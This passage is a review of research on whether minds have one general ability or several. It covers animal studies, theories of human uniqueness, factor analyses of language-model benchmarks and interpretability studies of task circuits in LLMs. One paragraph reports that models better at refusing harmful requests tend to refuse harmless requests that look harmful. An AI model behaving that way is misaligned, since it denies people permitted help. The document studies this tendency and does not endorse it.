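Burkart and colleagues argue that many animals have a general factor. The best evidence comes from mice, which are typically tested on finding their way through mazes, telling smells apart and learning to avoid danger. In most of these studies, one factor accounts for 30% to 40% of the differences in score. Burkart and colleagues put the figure for people at about 40%. Mice that score high on the factor also tend to have better working memory and attention. Training the mice's working memory raised their scores on the factor, but such training has had almost no effect on people's reasoning.

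Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks, and the average was only 0.185, which means one score accounts for about 3% of the variation in another.

The two findings are less contradictory than they look. Many animal studies use principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted total of the scores with the most variation. If there are *k* tasks and every pair correlates at *r*, this total accounts for

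share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*

of the variation. For five tasks with correlations of 0.185, the share is (1 + 4 × 0.185) ÷ 5, or 35%. That looks much like the human figure. But five completely unrelated tasks would give 20%, because the total always includes at least one task's worth of variation.

In Spearman's model, *g* accounts only for variation that the tasks share. If all the loadings are equal, each correlation is the square of a loading, so *g* would account for 18.5% of the variation. In the Scottish sample of people, the corresponding figure was 48%.

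We can also estimate the correlations between tasks from the share of variation that the first factor accounts for. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that this share was 38% to 43% in several experiments in which mice did five tasks. If all the correlations were equal, they would be between about 0.23 and 0.29. These mice therefore had a positive manifold, but a much weaker one than people usually have.

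Animals may have more general ability than the low average correlation suggests, because unreliable tests weaken correlations. If chance accounted for half the variation in every test, Spearman's correction for unreliability would double the average from 0.185 to 0.37. Positive correlations could also arise without general intelligence. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a 2022 study of a wild bird, points out that many animal tests require the subject to learn which cue goes with a reward. Animals that are good at this kind of learning could do well on tests with different names.

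Motivation can produce correlations too. Female marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys, often solve problems better than males. But they also care more about food, while males spend more time watching for danger. When researchers accounted for whether the males were paying attention, the difference disappeared. This kind of explanation has less support in mice, because anxiety-reducing drugs made them explore more without improving their test scores.

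Results since 2020 remain mixed. In 2024, the pigeon study found evidence of a general structure, and *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reported a common factor in dogs. The dog study sensibly treats this factor as only a statistical construct until further evidence connects it to general intelligence. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had objected to Burkart and colleagues, in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, that a pattern of variation between animals is different from a process inside each one. Thomson's sampling model showed the same for people. The evidence supports a weak positive manifold in several species, and the evidence for anything beyond that is strongest in mice.

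### Within a species and between species

Researchers also compare species by their average scores. Burkart and colleagues write *G* for a general factor in these averages, to distinguish it from *g*, which describes differences between individuals of one species. In 2006, Robert Deaner and colleagues combined nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates and found that some groups, especially the great apes, tended to do better on all of them. In 2011, Simon Reader and colleagues looked at reports of primates inventing behaviour, using tools, learning from others, extracting hidden food and deceiving each other. One factor accounted for 65% of the differences between 62 species. In both sets of data, species with larger brains tended to score higher.

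Evidence of a general factor across species (*G*) does not show that there is one across individuals within a species (*g*). Suppose three species average 20, 50 and 80 on a memory test and the same on a test of tool use. The species averages correlate perfectly, but within each species, the animals with the best memories might be no better than the others with tools. Larger brains could produce this pattern by giving more room to two separate mechanisms. Conversely, memory and tool use could go together within every species while some species specialise in one and some in the other.

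*General Intelligence in Another Primate* therefore argues that researchers need to study variation within species before they attribute *G* to the same causes as human *g*. The study tested 22 cotton-top tamarins on 11 tasks and found some evidence of a general factor. Few laboratories have hundreds of monkeys, so small samples are a common problem in this research.

Mixing individuals from several species brings further difficulties. *A Modular Mind?* used data from 99 animals of seven primate species and found neither *g* nor *G*. Burkart and colleagues reply that the average for a whole species is less noisy than one animal's score. They add that if the species in a sample have similar general ability, their specialities may hide it. Chimpanzees and bonobos have such specialities, and neither species was simply more intelligent. Bonobos did better on theory-of-mind tasks, while chimpanzees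 were better at using tools and understanding physical causes.

### One difference, a few, or one that builds the rest?

The same distinction matters for theories about what makes human minds unusual. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that the human ability to reason about relations between relations underlies most of the other differences between human and animal minds. For example, AA is like BB and unlike CD because the letters within each of the first two pairs are identical. The pairs have no letters in common, so to notice this you have to compare the relation within one pair to the relation within another. Analogies, theories about hidden causes and attributions of belief may all require such comparisons.

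Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi proposed in 2024 that humans differ from other animals mainly in how much information they can process, and that this greater capacity improves many abilities at once. They cite evidence that other animals can do simple versions of tasks once thought to be uniquely human. For instance, monkeys have learned to arrange brackets so that one pair sits inside another, a structure that also occurs in grammar.

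In his 2013 book *The Gap*, Thomas Suddendorf names two differences between humans and other animals. Humans can imagine scenarios and embed them in larger ones, as when someone plans what to do if a guest turns down an invitation. They also have a strong drive to exchange their thoughts with others.

Michael Tomasello, who helped create the test battery, thinks the crucial difference is shared intentionality, the ability and desire to share goals and attention with other people. Humans evolved this for cooperation, and it lets each generation build on what the last one learned. Cecilia Heyes agrees that social learning builds distinctively human abilities, but thinks children learn even imitation and theory of mind largely from other people. She calls these abilities "cognitive gadgets". In her view, the inherited differences are smaller and more general, such as greater sociability, attention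 to other people and capacity for learning.

| Theory | Prediction about separateness |
|---|---|
| Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli | Humans will be ahead in every ability, but only on tasks that require relations between relations |
| Cantlon and Piantadosi | The human lead will grow with the amount of information a task involves, whatever the ability |
| Suddendorf | Language, planning and theory of mind will not become fully human without both scenario-building and the drive to share thoughts |
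| Tomasello | Social abilities will separate from ape abilities first, and others will follow through culture |
| Heyes | Abilities will become separate through learning, and will differ with what a culture teaches |

The battery is only a partial test of these predictions. Most of its tasks involve very little information, so equal scores on the physical tasks are weak evidence against Cantlon and Piantadosi. The children's lead on tasks with hidden causes somewhat supports Penn and colleagues. However, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported in 2015 that two hooded crows could match pairs like AA and BB without specific training on such problems. Penn and colleagues had already suggested that animals could pass similar tests by judging how varied each set looks. If that doesn't explain the crows' success, the claim that only humans can compare relations is wrong.

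S.A. could still find number rules after he lost most of his grammar, so the two abilities depend on at least partly separate mechanisms in adults. This does not refute the theories that a single difference separates humans from other animals, because one evolutionary change could have made both abilities possible. Reading, similarly, develops from language but can be lost on its own.

Tomasello and Heyes both expect toddlers to do better than apes on social tasks, so it is difficult to choose between their theories. By two and a half, the German children had been using language for about a year and watching other people for longer. Heyes can point to the signers in Nicaragua, whose understanding of false beliefs improved when they learned to talk about mental states. Tomasello's theory would gain support if infants shared goals and attention before they had much chance to learn how from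 others. Raising apes with the same social experience as children would be an equally useful test, but too few apes have grown up among people, and their upbringing was never quite the same as a child's.

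## Whether language models have one general ability or several

Researchers can give hundreds of language models the same tasks, whereas they rarely have that many apes to test. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, and put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They can then correlate the columns and use factor analysis, as psychologists do with people's scores.

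Language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, and researchers disagree about why. *AI Cartography* (2026) calls the idea that each benchmark measures a separate ability "the naive assumption of many leaderboards". If that assumption were true, the scores would be uncorrelated.

### A positive manifold among models

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews two early studies whose pattern later work followed. In one of them, from 2023, Ryan Burnell and others compared 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as they expected with so few language models.

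In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, more than *g* usually does in people. They had hoped to sort the tests into abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no statistical model with those divisions fitted the data acceptably.

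Newer studies with stronger models have found much the same. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance, although a standard check supported keeping up to three factors.

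The research organisation Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a maths benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

Epoch AI also combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the underlying data, limited to benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and all its main weights are positive. The exact share is uncertain because Epoch AI estimated many missing scores from those of similar models.

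A second component barely exceeds what random data would produce. Models score high on it if they do well at long tasks on a computer but badly at vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, which is why it is called "Claudiness". The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so this component may not describe current models.

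### Which benchmarks go into the table

A large general factor could mean that models have one ability, or that benchmarks with different names measure the same thing. In psychology, a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is named after. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined the construct validity of AI benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by testing 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks, some because the models hardly differed on them and others because of formatting problems. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with each other. Of the four abilities they considered, only summarisation was distinct from the others.

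Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, sharing a scoring format predicted correlation about twice as strongly as testing the same ability did. Some benchmarks were multiple choice, some compared a written answer with the correct one, and some used another language model to grade the answer. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate because they reward the same way of answering.

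Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. In one test of social bias, the model is given the statement that Maria and John often go to the gym, and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that scores on this test correlated more strongly with reasoning scores than with other measures of bias.

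Factor analysis can find several dimensions in models when the tests differ enough. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. A single factor accounts for only 47% of the variance and fits badly, while three factors fit well. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that looked harmful. These behaviors are tendencies more than abilities, but the results show that factor analysis does not always produce one dominant factor.

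The usual benchmarks may also leave out some abilities. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a picture version of the pattern-completion puzzles that psychologists use to measure fluid reasoning. Scores on the puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could still be substantial. But researchers can't tell from a battery of mostly written questions whether visual reasoning is a separate ability.

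A single scale works even less well when people are included. Most people do almost perfectly on some visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single score can rank people and models correctly on both tests. A 2026 extension of Epoch's index that includes human baselines therefore has four axes: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks on a computer, and older question-answering tests.

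Those four axes depend on assumptions as well as scores. Only 6% of the table was filled in, and repeated runs produced consistent axes only when the analysis assumed, for instance, that experts are at least as good as other people at everything and that new models tend to improve on their predecessors. The fourth axis may partly reflect when the tests and models came out, because hardly anyone has given the older tests to recent models.

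### How release dates create correlations

Psychologists usually test people of similar ages, but a table of models may include releases from several years of rapid progress. That progress can produce a general factor even if the skills are unrelated.

Suppose that translation and geometry are unrelated skills, that developers improve both every year, and that four models come out each year. This invented table lists each model's translation score first and its geometry score second.

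| Release year | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20, 20 | 20, 40 | 40, 20 | 40, 40 |
| 2024 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 40 | 60, 60 |
| 2025 | 60, 60 | 60, 80 | 80, 60 | 80, 80 |

Within any one year, the correlation is zero, because the better translators are no better at geometry than the others. Across all 12 models, it is high. The yearly averages of 30, 50 and 70 have a variance of 267, and each skill has a variance of 100 within a year. The two skills share only the variation between years, so

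correlation = 267 ÷ (267 + 100) = 0.73

Ilić and Gignac also found an average correlation of 0.73. With five such skills, the first component would account for (1 + 4 × 0.73) ÷ 5, or 78%, of the variance, even though no general ability exists. Subtracting each year's average from the scores would remove the correlations completely.

In real data, some of the correlation remains after this kind of adjustment. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive.

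Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made a similar adjustment using 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as how long it may reason. Of the three factors Zhu extracted, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance before the adjustment and 59.6% afterwards. The drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. A standard test supported keeping only one factor both before and after the adjustment.

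If models had one general ability that improved each year, adjusting for release date would remove much of that ability along with any coincidental progress. Correlations that disappear after the adjustment are therefore not evidence against a general ability, though those that remain are evidence that models released at the same time share something.

Zhu also tested whether one number is enough to predict scores on four of the benchmarks, which imitate paid work or tasks with many steps. These four did not form a factor of their own, but three factors predicted the scores on each of them better than a simple average of the other benchmarks did, accounting for 81% of the variance compared with 77%. The average did better with a different family of prediction methods, which fitted these benchmarks less well overall. There may be some structure beyond the general factor, but it adds little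 to predictions for these models.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor grew and then shrank as developers began to specialise. The table gives the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths and programming.

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
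| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that these models, along with tools and more varied designs, separated abilities that had improved together.

Four models are far too few to establish this. Shuffling scores destroys any real correlation, yet when Krakauer shuffled those of the seven models from the third period, the first component still reached 64% about one time in 20. It would reach 64% more often with only four models. Krakauer accepts that nobody can test the last figure statistically.

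The fall from 92% to 80% is based on slightly more data, but rising scores could also explain it. On a five-benchmark version of the test, average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods. That left the models less room to differ, which could weaken the correlations by itself.

Krakauer also looked for trade-offs by removing the first component from the scores on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another. But arithmetic alone would produce about that average. The first component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to almost zero, and a model above its general level on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. If the remaining scores vary equally on every benchmark,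 the average correlation must be −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25.

Competition maths still correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This hints at a difference between hard reasoning and routine procedure, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only 19 models.

### Separating size from ability

Models released in the same month can still differ enormously in size, measured by the number of weights (also called parameters), and larger models tend to do better at most tasks. Kearns examined the effect of size in 4,395 models that had all done the same 19 tasks, which ranged from detecting sarcasm to following the positions of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size predicted. Size therefore explains part of the positive manifold,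 but not all of it.

Kearns then built size into the factor analysis. If *n* is the number of parameters, a simplified version is

ability<sub>k</sub> = *w*<sub>k</sub> log(*n*) + error

score<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> *L*<sub>ik</sub> ability<sub>k</sub> + error

In the first equation, *w*<sub>k</sub> is how much ability *k* grows with size, and the error term allows models of equal size to differ in ability. In the second, *L*<sub>ik</sub> is how much task *i* depends on ability *k*. Kearns also rescaled the scores to account for lucky guesses and the 100% maximum.

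An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, with 72% of the variance that the factors shared. The new model gave two large factors, with 41% and 36%, and a third with 14%. Kearns takes this as a sign that the dominant factor mostly reflected size. However, Kearns also fitted a version that rescaled the scores but left out size, and its factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and including size seems to have made little difference. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 92%. The general factor's apparent share of the variance can depend heavily on the scale of the scores.

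The evidence that including size improves the model is mixed. The model with size did better on the two measures that reward a good fit but penalise complexity, and slightly worse on other measures of fit. Kearns also left out each task in turn, used the lowest 80% of scores on it to learn how it related to the estimated abilities, and predicted the top 20%. The new model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The new model did better than the principal components method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

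Different abilities may also depend on different resources. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that skill at maths is more strongly associated with the amount of training data, and common-sense reasoning with the size of the model. If both were a single general ability, they should depend on the same resources. The evidence is only correlational, and developers who use more data may also choose it differently.

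### One ability or many that improve together

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the correlations. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one separately. Both worlds could produce the same table of scores, just as Spearman's and Thomson's theories could for people.

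AI history includes examples resembling each world. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, though they might do so even if it improved other abilities too.

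A benchmark unlike anything in the models' training could help show whether they have one general ability or several. If they have one, their scores on such a benchmark should still follow their ranking on other benchmarks. But outsiders usually don't know what a model's training contained, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unlike it. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so the well-known ones are a biased sample.

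A more direct test is to train a model on one skill and see which other skills improve. All of them should improve if the training raises a single general ability, and none should if it raises an independent one. If abilities share some of their parts, the result should fall in between. Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for answers or actions that a program can check.

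Training often transfers well to similar tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that a single round of training on coding tasks raised scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. Some of the gains came in harnesses that the training had never used, so the model had learned more than how to work within one testing program. But all six benchmarks involve carrying out tasks on a computer, and the 20-point gain was an increase from one to five completed tasks out of 20.

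Transfer to less similar tasks is unreliable. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared existing models before and after reinforcement learning, and also trained models on one subject at a time. In both studies, models improved greatly on tasks like those in the training, but the gains could vanish on tasks that needed a different pattern of reasoning.

Even a small change to a task can prevent most transfer. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes models that practised sorting data into one kind of branching structure. The practice helped little with a related structure that required one new operation, and only modestly when the original problem appeared in everyday language.

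The effect also depends on the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two models, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, that were given the same maths training. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. If maths training simply raised a general ability, both should have improved on those tasks too.

Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes small models trained to pick the best of several proposed answers. Training on maths made them better at choosing between computer programs, but training on programs barely helped with maths. The skills may be asymmetrical, as decoding and reading comprehension are. The training signal for programs was also less accurate, because a faulty program can pass a short set of tests, so the models trained on programs may have learned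 less.

These results are evidence against a single general ability, while the broad gains from coding practice are evidence against completely independent abilities. Together, they fit best with abilities that share some parts but that further training can change separately. They provide less evidence about a model's initial training on text. That training improves many abilities at once, but a large collection of text contains practice at nearly all of them, so we would expect broad improvement whether the model had one general ability or several independent ones.

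If the contingent view is mostly right, models can still become better at almost everything. Epoch AI expects developers to keep raising scores in all areas as long as they can afford the data and computing power, but they would have to pay for each improvement separately.

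## Separate circuits inside language models

One shared mechanism and several separate ones can produce the same benchmark scores, so researchers have started looking for separate parts inside language models. This is easier than looking for them in brains, because researchers can record every number a model calculates, change a few of them and run the model again on the same question. A circuit is the set of parts that produces a model's performance on a task. If two abilities have separate circuits, disabling one circuit should leave the other ability intact.

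### Finding the neurons for a task

A language model has dozens of layers, each containing thousands of units called neurons. Every neuron produces a number, called its activation, for each word or piece of a word in the text. A model with 70 billion parameters can have more than two million neurons.

To find the neurons that matter for a task, researchers write minimal pairs, which are two prompts with one difference that changes the right answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". A researcher could run the first prompt, replace one neuron's activation with its value from the second, and measure how much less likely "are" becomes. But testing two million neurons this way would take two million runs.

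Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once, from one run on each prompt and one backward pass that calculates slopes. The formula for neuron *i* is

attribution<sub>i</sub> = (*z*<sub>i</sub> − *z*′<sub>i</sub>) × ∂*m*/∂*z*<sub>i</sub>

where *z*<sub>i</sub> is the neuron's activation on the first prompt, *z*′<sub>i</sub> is its activation on the second, and *m* is how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". The last term is the slope, or how much *m* changes for each unit of change in the activation. Here are two invented neurons:

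| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation after "The keys on the table" | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Activation after "The key on the table" | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Slope | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Attribution | 0.6 | 0.03 |

Neuron B distinguishes the prompts more sharply, but neuron A matters 20 times as much because the choice of verb hardly depends on B.

The formula assumes that a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activation, which is only roughly true. Researchers therefore check the results by ablation. They disable the chosen neurons or replace their activations, then see which tasks the model does worse on.

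### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied this method to 46 tasks in four domains. The language tasks included grammatical agreement and the plurals of invented words. The formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and computer code. The physical reasoning tasks included judging whether an object floats, and the social reasoning tasks included judging how someone feels after losing a competition. The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters and publicly available weights, which the method requires. Developers have since released much stronger models.

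For each task, Han and colleagues took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attributions (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. They then gave the model one task while replacing the activations of another task's top neurons with their values on the other prompt in the pair. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks.

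| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

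Within domains, overlap was about four times as high as across them, and ablation did about ten times as much damage. All six models showed this pattern. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in damage was not statistically significant.

The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 points instead of 25.9, which is still far more than the loss across domains.

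Han and colleagues also asked one model how heat ages a rubber band. When they disabled its language neurons, it got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they disabled its physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached the wrong conclusions. This is a double dissociation, though it is only one example and they had to disable 5% of the neurons to see the effects.

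### How much do the circuits share?

Even tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons, so they don't rely on a single common module. If two tasks each have 2,000 top neurons, the 12.9% overlap within a domain means they share about 457, or 23% of each set. The 3.0% overlap across domains means they share about 117, or 6%. Two random sets of this size would share only about two, so tasks in different domains are not completely separate.

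The separation also depends on how many neurons count as part of a circuit. With the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap is 5.4 times as high within domains as across them. With the top 5%, it is only 1.4 times as high (14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them). Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, so chance does not explain most of the sharing across domains at this threshold. These circuits are nearly decomposable in Herbert Simon's sense, with strong separation among the most important neurons and much more sharing among the rest.

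Attribution patching can also miss shared neurons, because a neuron with the same activation on both prompts gets a score of zero even if the model can't do the task without it. Brain scans have the same problem when researchers subtract activity during a control task. Han and colleagues also calculated attributions only at the last position before the answer, so they could have missed neurons that help the model read the beginning of the question. This may be why damaging the language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by only half a point, even though many of those tasks were in ordinary English. The language neurons probably help the model choose a grammatical form more than they help it understand a question.

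The damage also depends on the type of ablation. Replacing an activation with its value from the other prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, while replacing it with an average value only removes information. In one model, the first method caused average losses of 14.9 points within physical reasoning and 32.9 within formal reasoning. The second caused losses of 1.8 and 8.0. Losses were larger within domains than across them with both methods, but the model could often work without the information in these neurons, presumably because other neurons carried much of it.

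### Could wording explain the groups?

Physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings, so the circuits might reflect topics instead of kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by applying the same analysis to GPT-2, a 2019 model with only 124 million parameters. A model had to answer both versions of a question correctly, so chance performance was 25%. GPT-2 scored 77% on language but only 3% on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social reasoning. The reasoning scores were low mostly because it gave the same answer to both versions.

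GPT-2's neurons separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those three from each other, so the questions alone don't produce four groups. However, GPT-2 also represents word meanings less well than a large model does, so this comparison can't fully distinguish the effect of reasoning from the effect of topic.

As a more direct control, Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups by how similar their prompts were in wording or meaning, then scored how well the groups matched the four domains, with 1 being a perfect match and 0 being chance. Grouping by the best measure of meaning scored 0.39, while grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted.

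Given these controls, topic probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, but question format may still contribute. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tend to correlate, and prompts with the same format might also use some of the same neurons. Researchers could test this by putting physical and social questions into identical templates.

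### Do the groups match the brain?

Han and colleagues conclude that the models' organisation mirrors the brain's. They chose the four domains because neuroscientists have linked each to its own brain network, and they set the sorting method to make four groups. The close match shows that the domains divide these tasks well, but not that four is the natural number of parts. The tasks also leave out tool use and memory of past events.

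Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so the comparison with the brain is partly a hypothesis. They assign logic, arithmetic and code to the multiple-demand network, but Kean, Fung and colleagues found that deduction activated a different set of areas. If that finding is right, a circuit that groups logic with arithmetic does not match how the brain groups them. The social domain is broad. Only one of its nine tasks is about what someone believes, and the others cover emotions, goals, roles and norms.

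Another approach starts from the model's own activity. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped internal features by which tasks activated them. They tried between 10 and 300 groups, and 270 scored best on a combination of measures. Suppressing the groups linked to an ability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated groups did. Most of these tests used a model with only two billion parameters. The 270 groups are a finer division than the four domains and don't contradict them.

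### Neurons that respond and neurons that matter

Earlier researchers borrowed a method from brain imaging that finds the units that respond most to one kind of material. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and picked out the units that responded more to the sentences. In ten of the models, they then set the top 1% of these units to zero. Given "The quick brown fox", these models produced gibberish. They still continued with "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were disabled instead.

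The results for reasoning were mixed. Comparing hard sums with easy ones identified units that seemed specialised for demanding problems in only three of ten models. Comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs identified units that seemed specialised for theory of mind in four of the ten. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, so larger ones might be more specialised.

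Model size doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used the same comparisons on 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters. Disabling the most responsive units did no more damage than disabling random ones. Disabling the "maths" units harmed performance on theory-of-mind tests more than disabling the "theory-of-mind" units did.

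These failures are weak evidence against separate circuits, because the method finds units that respond to a task but doesn't check whether the answer depends on them. In the agreement example, it would pick neuron B over neuron A. The success with language is also open to doubt, for a related reason. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* points out that some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. The method could easily select these neurons, and setting them to zero can damage everything a model does. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that a model without its language units can't do any task given in words.

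*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also gives evidence for shared parts within language, reporting that several kinds of agreement share units. Disabling the units for a grammatical phenomenon lowered performance on it by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units.

### Circuits that work alone

A circuit may be necessary for a task without being enough to do it. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* therefore looked for circuits that could do a task by themselves. In each of five models, the researchers found a set of connections for each of the ten main tasks that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance while the rest of the network behaved as if it had read a different prompt. These circuits contained about 0.7% to 3% of the model's connections.

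The circuits for different formal language tasks shared few connections, which is evidence against a single network for formal language in the models. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, compared with 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. The division between formal and functional tasks was clearer when the researchers used one task's circuit to do another task. A formal circuit typically recovered 11% of normal performance on another formal task, and a functional circuit recovered 14% on another functional task. Circuits used on tasks from the other group recovered only 1% or 5%, depending on the direction.

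The weak division in overlap fits the results of Han and colleagues better than it may seem. Preserving 85% of performance requires many less important connections, and Han's domains also became less distinct when the circuits included weaker neurons. All the circuits in the earlier study also passed through the same large blocks of neurons. Two tasks can use the same block but different neurons within it, which is roughly what Han and colleagues found.

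Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, looked for something much smaller. At each layer, a model represents its current state as thousands of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They looked for the fewest directions in this space that a model needs to judge simple arguments, such as "If the desk is cool, then it is pink. The desk is pink. Therefore, the desk is cool." (This is invalid, because the desk could be pink without being cool.)

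In the middle layers, one direction was enough for one model to handle the arguments, and another model needed two. When the researchers removed everything else, accuracy on the arguments stayed at about 99%, while factual knowledge, word recall and arithmetic collapsed. Removing only these directions reduced accuracy on the arguments to chance but barely affected the other tasks. The results were similar with invented words, so they did not depend on familiar vocabulary.

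That is strong evidence that judgments of validity can be separate from other abilities, but it doesn't show that one or two directions perform the logic. They may only carry the result, like the wire between a calculator and its screen. Earlier layers needed more directions, which fits this interpretation. In one model's last tested layer, the directions seemed to control only whether it answered "1" or "2". Performance on longer deductions also fell under both procedures, so they need these directions and something else.

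### Why would a network specialise?

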